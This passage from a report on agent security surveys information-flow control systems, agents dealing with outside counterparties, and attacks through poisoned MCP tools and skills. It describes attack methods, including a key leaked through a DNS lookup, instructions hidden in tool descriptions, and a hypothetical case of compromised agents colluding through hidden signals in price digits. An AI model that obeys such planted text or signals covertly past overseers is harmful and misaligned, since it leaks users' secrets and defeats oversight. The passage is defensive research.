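Microsoft's example policy for chat messages requires only one of the two, which is known as robust declassification. An agent may send data to someone outside the reader set only if no untrusted text could have prompted the message. If Ana tells the purchasing agent to send the budget to the supplier and the agent has read only trusted data, the software allows the message on the assumption that she meant it. Once the agent has opened the supplier's catalogue, which is untrusted, the software asks her first. The policy therefore guards against injections, but not against an agent that misunderstands Ana before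 it has read anything untrusted.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built these rules into FIDES, a planner developed at Microsoft. FIDES hides a tool result behind a named variable if showing it to the planning model would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The variable keeps its own label, so if the planner passes it to an email tool, the software still checks who may read the contents. A simpler planner would combine the labels of all tool results into one label for the whole conversation, so after reading a single untrusted email, it could take no sensitive action for the rest of the task.

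The planner can either open the variable and accept the more restrictive label, or have an isolated model answer a question about it, as in a dual-LLM design. FIDES also labels each answer by how much information it can carry. A policy might let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email decide whether to create a calendar event, but refuse free text from the same email.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The first four columns give the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the number of successful injections in a separate test, after the researchers removed cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged.

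| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four groups, eight percentage points more than the basic agent with the same checks but 34 points less than the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside.

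The zero attack counts depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked every field that an AgentDojo attack targets as untrusted, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. They also didn't count attacks that changed only the wording of a result. For example, a malicious email could still make the agent send an empty summary.

FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. Suppose an agent emails one supplier if the budget is above €10,000 and another if it is below. Neither email contains the budget, but the supplier who receives one learns something about it. To prevent this, FIDES would have to forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of agent programs, warns that an attacker can make such leaks efficient and so might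 extract much more than one fact.

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. An attacker files a report with instructions to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The framework lets the agent open the file but blocks the public comment, because the agent's context then contains private data.

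If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, which can remove the protection without warning. Coarse labels can also be wrong. For example, GitHub's MCP server can now label everything from a private code repository as trusted, including any outside text that an employee had pasted there.

### Flowsh

FIDES can check an email before the agent sends it because an email tool's effects are predictable. Coding agents, and increasingly office agents, also use a shell, a command line for running programs. A single shell command can start a script that opens dozens of files and connections, so software can't reliably predict its effects.

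Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, runs each command in a sandbox, records the files the command opens and the servers it contacts, and joins their labels with the label of the agent's context. It holds back changes to files until the command finishes, then either applies them or asks the user. It checks web requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. Flowsh also stores the labels with the files, so notes that an agent writes from confidential data stay labelled confidential when a later session opens them.

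Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks they had written and 19 attacks built from those tasks. Like Willison, they assumed that malicious text gives the attacker full control of the model. They ran the tests once with an ideal approver, who allowed every harmless action and refused every attack, and once with no approver.

| | Tasks completed, ideal approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Attack success, no approver |
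|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox (allows everything) | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox (common allowlist) | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox (read-only files, package sites only) | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With an approver, Flowsh kept most of the lax sandbox's usefulness while requesting far fewer approvals. The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where Flowsh needed 0.4 approvals per completed task and the lax sandbox needed 9.7. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first approval request was about the attack, which should reduce approval fatigue.

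Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of tasks whose inputs were either all trusted or all public, but only six of 27 runs of tasks that needed both untrusted and confidential data. A purchasing agent that reads suppliers' quotes and an internal budget needs both, so it would still depend heavily on a person. With the ideal approver, Flowsh completed 21 of the 27, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether real users make better decisions with the information Flowsh gives them. Flowsh also took 17–34% longer than the lax sandbox and used 17–55% more tokens.

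### Label creep

In an ordinary program, software can often trace a result to the specific variables it came from. In a language model, any part of the context may influence any word of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem. For now, to guarantee that no label is missed, software has to give each output the combined labels of everything the model read.

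As the agent reads more, its labels can only become more restrictive. Suppose the purchasing agent checks the budget, and Ana later asks it to send the supplier a delivery address, which isn't secret. Because the agent has read the budget, the software still treats the message as readable only by Ana and Ben, and blocks it. This is label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until they block useful actions. Starting a new session clears the labels, but it also erases whatever the agent had learned.

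Researchers have tried to identify which inputs affected a model's output. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that finds the messages that influenced a reply and has the model generate it again from only those messages. The new reply can have a less restrictive label because the model didn't see the other messages. *GIF* (2026) instead estimates how much each token in the context influenced the output.

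*Sightline* (2026) also estimates which inputs flow into each tool call. With a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent, it removed 50.0% of the label creep on AgentDojo but missed flows in 3.9% of episodes. Almost all the calls that carried out an attack kept the label of the text that had caused them. Reducing label creep this way may be a good trade-off for many companies, but it replaces a guarantee with an error rate, and attackers can look for the flows the method misses.

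### The Wisconsin simulation

A company can also arrange its agents so that labels spread less. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, investigates how much this can reduce the spread. The researchers simulated the spread without running any language models.

In most of the simulations, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The program divided the calls among the agents and marked some as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call or handled its result was labelled sensitive until the task ended. If two agents had no direct link, the result passed through other agents, which also received the label. Gregory and colleagues compared a mesh, where every agent is linked to every other, with a ring, a star with a coordinator in the middle, a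 hierarchy and five random networks.

They measured utility loss as the share of calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran with one:

𝓛(τ, *G*) = number of high-sensitivity tool calls / total number of tool calls

Here τ is the task and *G* is the network of agents. They also calculated the excess loss, 𝓛(τ, *G*) − 𝓛(τ, *G*_min), where *G*_min directly links only the agents that need each other's results. For example, if 14 of the 20 calls are sensitive in a star network and 13 would be sensitive in *G*_min, the loss is 70% and the excess loss is five percentage points.

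Networks with more direct links lost less utility. Across nine networks of five agents, the rank correlation between utility loss and density (the share of possible links that exist) was as strong as −0.96. In a star, by contrast, the coordinator relays every message, so it picks up a sensitive label early and passes it on. The effect was small despite the strong correlation. With four sensitive calls, the excess loss was about five points for the star, four for the hierarchy and three for the ring.

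Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent handled less of the task. However, the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. A mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so going from five agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest that sparser random networks can come close to a mesh with, on average, 70% fewer links. In the five-agent comparison behind that suggestion, however, the random network had seven of the ten possible links, only 30% fewer than a mesh.

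Assigning sensitive calls to particular agents also helped. For example, a company could let one agent handle all its banking and keep financial data from the others.

The loss formula overstates the harm in one respect, because a call with a sensitive label may still be allowed. It also counts the sensitive calls themselves, so if half the calls are sensitive, no arrangement can bring the loss below 50%. But even in *G*_min, labels spread along links the task requires. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent the loss, and that companies also need a safe way to relax labels.

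### Declassification

To declassify data is to relax its label deliberately, and with authorisation, so that someone can release or use it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents, draws on earlier work that sorts release policies by what someone may release, who may release it, where and when. For example, Ana might let the agent email one supplier the maximum price for one order, once. The rest of the budget would keep its label.

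The release should also contain as little as possible. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a system for checking what agents disclose, first tries to leave sensitive data out, then to make it less precise, then to mask it, and finally asks for consent. Masking comes late partly because a masked field can still reveal something. For instance, a reader who sees a blank after "reason for dismissal" learns that the company dismissed the person.

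Permission to read the budget doesn't by itself give Ana the right to share it. The company has to decide who may share it, and the agent can't acquire that right from a document. Zhou and Zhang point out that a trusted directory can supply the right address for a recipient but has no authority to approve a disclosure. Similarly, a digital signature proves who wrote a message, but not that it's safe to follow its instructions.

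In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose releasing data, but only trusted code can release it. The code checks that the value has an approved form, such as a time interval or a file path, and that it goes only to the permitted field. A free-text explanation from the model can't qualify. *Agent libOS* also ties each approval to the exact content and recipient and lets the agent use it only once, so an attacker can't get approval for one message and send another.

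Such code is harder to write for ordinary prose, so some designs give the decision to a second model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), this model sees only the protected records and the proposed message, and outputs only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation could leak the records. The attacker can't prompt it directly, but may still influence the message it judges. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that a model used as the final check remains open to adversarial inputs. *Agent libOS* offers a sensible compromise, in which a classifier can veto a release or refer it to a person, but can't approve one.

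### Planning to need fewer approvals

Even a good approval process becomes a burden if the agent triggers it unnecessarily. In one FIDES test, the agent fetched a list of Slack channels even though the user had already named the channel. The list contained untrusted data, which made the agent's label more restrictive.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that the planner knows the labels and the rules. Before opening untrusted data, its agent, Prudentia, has to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. Prudentia can also ask the user for endorsement, the trust equivalent of declassification, which lets it treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.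 But if the list also contains a malicious eleventh item that the user misses, the endorsement covers that item too.

On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals over all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks and FIDES 50.1%. The planner may make poor choices, but it can't switch off the label checks, so better planning doesn't weaken the security rules.

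Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because they thought that whether to release private data depends too much on the situation. The user approves each message instead. This caution makes sense because the company can't undo a release. *Agent libOS* checks the content and the recipient beforehand, but can't control what the recipient does afterwards. Once the supplier knows Ana's maximum price, its agent can use that figure in the next negotiation, however the company labelled it.

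## Which assumptions fail outside the perimeter

The four defences block different things, but all of them rely on the company's control over the place where its agent works.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Access to files, credentials and addresses outside the boundary | Harm through shared files and approved destinations | One enforcer runs the machine and the network, and there are few exits to guard |
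| Limits on tools and permissions | Calls that the policy doesn't allow | Harmful uses and combinations of allowed calls | The company knows the tools and counterparties in advance and can revoke permissions |
| Fixed plans | New steps that untrusted text tries to add | False values, and the choice between planned branches | Trusted sources are enough to work out the steps, using known tools |
| Information-flow control | Secrets going to the wrong readers, and untrusted data triggering sensitive actions | Leaks through the agent's choice of action, and mistakes in labels or approvals | Everyone who handles the data gives the labels the same meaning, and one enforcer checks every exit |

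The enforcing software also has to check every request that crosses the boundary, a condition that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls complete mediation. This is hard to achieve even inside one company. Claude Code, for example, asked for approval before many commands that could contact an unknown server, but it let one simple network command run without approval. Hidden text in a code file could make Claude Code run that command with a secret key in the server name, which sent the key out when the computer looked up the name. Once someone finds such a gap, a company can close it on its own machines but not on a supplier's.

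Suppose Ana needs 50 chairs by March, and none of the company's approved suppliers can deliver them in time. The purchasing agent searches the web and finds a supplier the company has never dealt with. That supplier uses its own agent to answer enquiries.

### Isolation

If the network allows only approved suppliers, the agent can't ask the new supplier for a price. Ana could have the supplier's address approved, but as Anthropic found with Cowork, approving an address means approving everything the agent can do there. Here that includes sending any text to a counterparty that can store it, act on it or pass it on. The sandbox doesn't limit what the two agents tell each other, because the task requires them to talk.

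A company may also be wrong about where its system ends. Reid and colleagues warn that if its customers or suppliers use their own agents, the company has an independently run agent in its system that it hasn't planned or tested for. A separate entrance for agents wouldn't solve this, because an undeclared agent can use the entrance meant for people. They write that in an open environment there is "no perimeter to contain failures within".

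### Tool policies

Some tool limits work with any counterparty. A company's payment tool can block orders above €5,000 whoever the seller is. But the company can't write rules for the services of a supplier it doesn't know exists. A general rule, such as allowing messages to any supplier, would permit the contact without controlling what follows.

When one owner chose an agent's model, tools and permissions, the agent did not need to check who ran each component. Xu (2026) explains in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* that this does not hold on an open network. The purchasing agent would have to find out who runs the supplier's agent, whether its listing is current and whether the directory that returned the listing had any authority to include it. The supplier's agent would have to check whether a request in the name of a well-known company came from that company. Xu proposes a shared registry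 to answer these questions, so a company that used it would be relying on the people who run it.

Testing tools in combination also depends on the combination staying the same. In *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) expect agents from different organisations to form temporary groups as tasks arise, so the members may never have worked together. People may also be unable to review new tools by hand as fast as agents can write them. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship on MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, though a tool written by an AI isn't necessarily unsafe.

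### Fixed plans

When the purchasing agent compared three approved suppliers, it could plan the whole purchase in advance because it had the same question for each. The new supplier's agent replies by asking whether grey chairs would do, whether the company could take 40 in March and 10 in April, and whether it would pay upfront for a discount. What the purchasing agent should do next depends on these messages.

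A plan with a loop could handle repeated counter-offers on price, and a designer could add branches for colour and delivery dates, but the plan fails when the supplier raises something nobody foresaw. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about CaMeL and FIDES, which it describes as assuming that trusted sources, such as the user's request, determine the permitted actions. In an open conversation between agents, some legitimate instructions come from the other party.

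A supplier's agent can also try one approach, read the reply and try another, whereas the text of a malicious web page stays the same however the company's agent reacts. These attempts may look like ordinary business messages, so the company may have no suspicious text to detect.

### Labels

Ana might tell the new supplier her maximum price for this order. Inside the company, the figure keeps its "confidential" label wherever the agent copies it, but the supplier's software can drop or ignore the label. Even a supplier that respected the label might interpret it differently, since "confidential" may mean that only the sales team can see the figure in one firm and that every employee can in another. A contract could define the word and give Ana's company a claim after a breach, but it wouldn't stop the supplier's agent from using the figure.

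Labels on incoming data have the same weakness. If the supplier's agent marks its offer as trusted, that is only the supplier's claim, so the purchasing agent still has to treat the offer as untrusted.

If Ana's maximum price later turned up in another supplier's calculations, her company would struggle to find out how it got there. Ko and colleagues point out that each organisation keeps its own logs, with its own audit tools and rules on how long to keep data. Legal or privacy rules may prevent an organisation from sharing its logs.

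### Revoking and undoing

Inside the perimeter, the company can stop an agent, cancel its tokens and restore a file from a backup. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harm a defender can reverse from harm it can only contain. For example, revoking a leaked credential prevents further misuse but doesn't make the credential secret again. Ana's company can end the negotiation at any time, but it can't delete her maximum price from the supplier's records.

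Agreements are also hard to reverse. Some databases let several users make changes at once and cancel any change that conflicts with another. This works because the database can delay or undo each change. But Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* that an agent may do something irreversible while it is still composing a message, even if the message never arrives. The purchasing agent might cancel a smaller order with an approved supplier while writing to accept a new supplier's offer, then learn that the new supplier has sold the chairs to someone else.

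A failure that spreads through services shared by many organisations is harder still to stop. Reid and colleagues compare the problem with financial markets, where circuit breakers pause trading during a crash. A similar pause for agents would have to work across platforms run by different operators. Nobody has set one up, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone else's business.

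### Influence and disclosure

To buy sensibly from a stranger, the purchasing agent has to let the stranger's messages influence what it does. To get a useful offer, it also has to disclose something about what the company wants. The defences are designed to block both flows. Placing the order conflicts with the first rule of information-flow control, because the decision to buy depends on an untrusted offer. Sending the enquiry requires an exception to the second rule whenever it contains information that outsiders may not read.

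To block all influence from a supplier, a company's purchasing agent would have to take the same actions whatever messages the supplier sent, so it would place the same order at any quoted price. To block all disclosure of the company's private information, the agent would have to send the supplier the same replies whatever that information was, so it would send the same enquiry whether the company needed 50 chairs or none.

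The company therefore has to choose how much of each flow to permit. A person can approve occasional exceptions for internal work, but a negotiation with a stranger may need one in almost every round. Without those approvals, the restrictions could keep the agent from finishing its work. In the Flowsh tests, an agent with no approver failed most runs of tasks that needed both untrusted and confidential data. A negotiation could need more exceptions than those tasks did, because each reply leads to another message.

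Small disclosures add up. Suppose the supplier's agent knows that Ana's maximum is somewhere between €0 and €128 a chair. It asks whether €64 would be acceptable and uses the answer to choose the next price to ask about. After seven truthful answers, it knows her maximum to within €1, because 128/2⁷ = 1. Each answer reveals at most one bit and looks like normal bargaining. The purchasing agent could refuse to answer or could bluff, but Reid and colleagues note that a counterparty can also learn from patterns of refusal and concession.

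Confidential information can also leak in pieces from different agents. In an example from Ko and colleagues, an outside contractor asks a payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks a personnel agent who the best-paid person there is. Each answer may be acceptable alone, but together they reveal that person's salary. A company that owns both agents could at least compare their logs, but if the agents belonged to two companies, neither would see the whole leak. In Chugh and colleagues' experiments, a professor's agent revealed calendar entries in every run in response to ordinary-looking requests for availability.

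Good influence is equally hard to tell from bad. The supplier's agent may say that the chairs need assembly, or that a competitor has gone out of business. Each claim should affect the decision only if it is true. Both are plausible, so the purchasing agent needs outside evidence to tell which one to believe.

### Possible pairs and actual links

The mesh formula from the Wisconsin simulation, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, also gives the number of possible pairs of agents on an open network. Twenty agents have 190 possible pairs, and 1,000 agents have 499,500. Most of these pairs will never exchange a message. If each of 1,000 agents deals with ten others, they use 5,000 links, or about 1% of the possible pairs. If 999 of them deal only with the other one, a marketplace agent, they use 999 links.

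The work of monitoring messages depends mainly on the links in use, so the number of possible pairs overstates it. The number of pairs matters more when someone has to write rules in advance. A company's administrator can list the links its agents need and block the rest. On an open network of 1,000 agents, nobody knows which of the 499,500 possible pairs will want to do business, so organisations can't agree terms for each pair beforehand. If each agent had a different owner, a common set of rules would need only 1,000 acceptances.

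Checking every pair of agents still wouldn't be enough. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems non-compositional, meaning that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe group. They describe an experiment in which an attacker split a task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them. Each model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. The result shows that testing each model separately can miss a danger, but not how independent agents would behave, because one attacker controlled the whole exchange. A thousand agents can form more than 166 million groups of three, far too many to test.

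### Two options for open settings

An organisation can choose not to deploy agents in open environments. Reid and colleagues set out two options for organisations that do, and say these lead to opposite designs.

One option is to lock down the agent's scope by giving it a narrow goal, standard procedures and a set of tools that can't cause serious harm even in combination. Suitable jobs include answering common customer questions, helping customers choose from a catalogue and turning submitted documents into structured records. Testers play a hostile counterparty, then the agent's own model trying to break its restrictions. A locked-down purchasing agent could send the new supplier a standard enquiry, record the price and delivery date, and pass them to Ana. It couldn't negotiate or place the order, so the company would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

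The other option is to keep a general-purpose agent and build trust through voluntary shared institutions, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance because several independent authorities operate in the same setting. The agent has to connect to services that support shared standards, find other agents that have adopted them and verify that those agents comply. This keeps the agent more useful, but the company then depends on registries and reputation systems it doesn't control. These can fail, and the agents they are supposed to check may attack them. They also cover only those who choose to join, and Reid and colleagues consider them largely immature.

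Shared institutions don't make a counterparty safe. Reid and colleagues would have agents distrust counterparties by default, even those that have cooperated so far, because an adversary can build a good record to exploit later. They also recommend written rules on which counterparties an agent may deal with and for what stakes, and hard limits on how often it can act and how much it can consume. A general-purpose agent on an open network would therefore keep many of the restrictions of a locked-down one.

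For purchasing, combining the two looks more practical than either extreme. The agent could talk to any supplier but commit the company only to small orders, with a person approving larger ones. Capping order size would limit the money lost on a bad deal but not what the agent reveals while bargaining, so the company also shouldn't tell it the full budget.

### The analogy with the web

People deal with strangers on the web every day, mostly without serious harm. The browser isolates each page, encryption protects the connection, and a shopper sends the shop little more than what fits in the order form. Fixed message formats might make dealings between agents similarly safe.

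*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why the comparison between agents and web browsers is imperfect. A browser usually loads a page's scripts from explicit addresses over an encrypted connection, so it knows where they came from. The site's owner decides which scripts to include and can restrict their sources with a list called a Content Security Policy. Sandboxed frames limit what embedded content can do. An agent, however, often can't establish where an instruction came from, and it has no dependable equivalent of a sandboxed frame for following a new instruction with reduced authority. Users also give agents vague tasks and expect them to pick up further instructions along the way, so nobody decides in advance which instructions to allow, as a site's owner does with scripts.

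The browser also leaves the decision to a person. It stops a shop's page from reading the shopper's files, but it doesn't check whether the shop's claims are true. An agent that reads the page and decides for the shopper is therefore exposed to content that the browser doesn't check.

A fixed format can protect the agent by keeping the supplier's sentences away from it. Abdelnabi and colleagues built a converter that turns each incoming message into a small set of fields for one kind of task, such as booking travel. They define the format as 𝓛 = (𝒦, 𝒱, 𝒯), where 𝒦 is the set of permitted fields, 𝒱 gives the permitted values or type for each field, and 𝒯 sets constraints on the types. The conversion has three stages:

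1. A language model reads the message and fills in the fields.
2. Ordinary software deletes any field or value that the format doesn't allow.
3. The software replaces names with placeholders, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" becomes "hotel_3".

An attacker may fool the model in the first stage, but the second stage lets through only permitted fields and values, and there is no field for an urgent plea or a new instruction. The converter translates whatever the supplier writes, so the company can use it without the supplier's agreement. This is an advantage over labels and shared plans, which need the other side to cooperate.

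A second filter protects the user's data by rewriting personal records before the user's agent sees them, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area". The filter never reads the outside agent's messages, so they can't influence it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested both filters on 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 10.2% for privacy attacks and from 60.4% to 3.4% for security attacks, which try to manipulate the agent's choices or actions. The table shows how much each filter contributed in the travel tests.

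| GPT-5, travel planning | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Rewritten personal data only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Fixed message format only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The fixed format stopped almost all the security attacks on its own, and the difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. The agents remained useful. During privacy attacks, GPT-5 covered about 96% of the required parts of the task with or without the filters, although Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 90.5% to 86.7% with them. Models that resist manipulation well have less to gain from the filters. Without any filter, only 4.4% of the security attacks in the travel setting succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.

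These results answer much of the objection for standard purchases. Ana's company could define fields for price, quantity, material and delivery date, and the supplier's agent couldn't slip in an instruction. But the test conditions favoured the filters, because a model had learned the fields from harmless conversations in the same three areas, so the formats suited the services on offer. The filters worked nearly as well for users whose conversations the model hadn't learned from, but the researchers didn't test an unfamiliar kind of business.

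### Where free-form exchange escapes

A supplier can still lie in a valid field. The €80 quote for a chair that costs €120 would pass the converter's checks. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that the converter may even make such lies harder to spot, because it removes wording that might have seemed suspicious. They regard false offers as ordinary fraud, which existing markets control through booking confirmations, legal liability and reputation. However, they note that some future agent networks may lack these protections.

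The supplier's agent can also offer real products that Ana doesn't need. About three-quarters of the remaining security failures involved manipulation of the user's preferences, mostly in insurance, where the outside agent proposed valid extras the user hadn't asked for. No format can reject these without information about what the user wants. Most of the remaining privacy failures came from rules that let through too much detail, such as an exact sum where a range would have been enough. Vague details, such as a region, a family's size and a rare allergy, can also identify a person when combined.

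Valid fields can also carry hidden signals. Ko and colleagues imagine a compromised purchasing agent that writes a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45 to tell another company's stock agent when to exaggerate its needs. Both versions pass a format check, and neither company's auditor sees enough to connect the prices with the inflated stock. Software could remove the extra zero, but the agents could then signal with the last digit of the price. A price between €0.00 and €999.99 has 100,000 possible values, enough to carry more than 16 bits, and the field can't be fixed to one value because prices have to vary. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that some hidden communication is undetectable even to an overseer who reads every message. They suggest limiting permissions, resources and shared data so that the harm stays bounded even if nobody notices the signal.

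The hardest cases are messages that don't fit any of the format's fields. Suppose the supplier can't deliver all 50 chairs by March but offers to lend Ana some used ones until the rest arrive. A format with fields for price, quantity and date would leave out the loan, even though this might be the best offer available. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect this problem to grow in open-ended work such as programming, where more of the content has to be free text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider free-form communication essential for agents to handle a wide range of tasks.

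A richer formal language wouldn't remove the difficulty. Researchers designed such languages for agents in the 1990s. One of them, KQML, relied on formal descriptions of an agent's beliefs and intentions. Chugh and colleagues consider this approach unworkable for language models, whose internal states are opaque. They instead propose formal rules for particular tasks, such as who may speak next and who may postpone a meeting. But even their scheduling rules might let agents explain a meeting's purpose in free text, which a separate model would check for manipulation.

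Ana's company could handle the offer of used chairs in a similar way, with an isolated model flagging unusual messages for Ana to read. This would work for occasional surprises, but if most negotiations contained one, Ana would be doing much of the negotiating herself. To avoid that, the company would have to let its agent read the supplier's own words, and rely on the agent's resistance to manipulation and on limits to what it can spend or reveal.

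## What happens when agents from different owners meet

Letting the purchasing agent read a supplier's own words makes sense only if agents rarely harm one another. Most of the evidence on this comes from simulations, where researchers control every agent and can repeat a test. The real-world evidence consists mainly of attacks found on public platforms, and it doesn't show how many interactions went well.

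### Poisoned tool descriptions

Agents with different owners can affect one another without exchanging a message, because many of them use the same tools. MCP makes this sharing easy. Anyone can publish an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools, and any agent that supports the protocol can use it:

1. The software around the agent connects to the server and requests a list of its tools.
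2. The server returns each tool's name and a description in ordinary language, which the software adds to the model's context.
3. When the user makes a request, the model chooses a tool by its description and writes a call.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result.

The server's owner gets text into the model's context before the agent has called any tool. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the agent in a tool's description. For example, the description of a supposed security tool might include an instruction to read a secret key before any work on files. The agent then reads the key with its ordinary file tool, so blocking calls to the malicious tool doesn't prevent this.

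Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in *MCPTox* alongside 353 real tools from 45 live servers. They wrote the malicious descriptions themselves and inserted them into the agents' prompts, so the study measures how agents respond, not how common poisoned servers are. An attack succeeded if the agent tried to carry out the harmful action with a legitimate tool. The average success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful type of attack changed one detail of an action the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and had a success rate of 46.7%. Every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks.

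These models are old, and newer ones resist other kinds of injection much better, so the rates are probably lower today. But Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to fool, because they follow instructions better. In four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the attacks' average success rate from 15.0% to 44.5%. Size had no consistent effect. Any improvement since then probably comes more from training against such attacks than from general ability, and even a well-trained model still has to read descriptions that strangers wrote.

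It is also getting harder to know who wrote a tool. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the source of the UK AI Security Institute's figures on AI authorship, covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers. The share of *new* servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% to 62% between January 2025 and February 2026. Among all the servers, the share was 28%. The study counted a server if its project files or history contained even one label left by a coding agent. This misses unlabelled assistance, but it also counts servers that people wrote almost entirely themselves.

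### Poisoned skills

Agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions, example code and sometimes scripts for a kind of task. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that one public marketplace listed more than 630,000 skills without requiring any security review. They hid malicious code in the examples that a skill provides for the agent to copy. The skill contains no explicit instruction to do anything harmful, but an agent that treats the example as good practice may reproduce the code and run it.

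Qu and colleagues generated 1,070 such skills and tested them on eight combinations of model and agent software. They assumed the agent had already loaded the skill.

| Agent software and model | Wrote or ran malicious code | Ran it | Ended in a technical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
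| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The percentages include runs that crashed, which makes two of the combinations look safer than they were. Codex with GPT-5.4 has the lowest figure in the first column, but it wrote or ran malicious code in about 30% of the runs that didn't crash. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 did so in 76% of its runs that didn't crash.

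The software around the model strongly affected how often it ran malicious code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the code more than four times as often in OpenHands, which relies on the model's own judgement, as in Claude Code, which adds its own checks. Plainly worded malicious instructions never worked on Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, so a test that used only those would have missed the problem. Scanning the skills beforehand caught 90.7% of them, but 2.5% got past both the scanner and the model. Qu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, who confirmed four security problems and fixed two.

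Attackers already publish malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) documents 157 confirmed cases. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), a later paper on detecting malicious skills, these came from a collection of 98,380, or about one in 630. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills from seven registries that found 400 malicious ones. Of these, 262 were in three registries that already had some protection. Both counts are minimums, because researchers can confirm only what their scanners flag.

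A registry can hold many malicious skills even when the average across registries is low. *SKILLLITE* cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about a fifth of the skills there. In June 2026 the European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, described another skill that tricked both developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. These cases show that attacks through skills work outside the laboratory, but not how many agents they harmed.

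### OpenClaw and Moltbook

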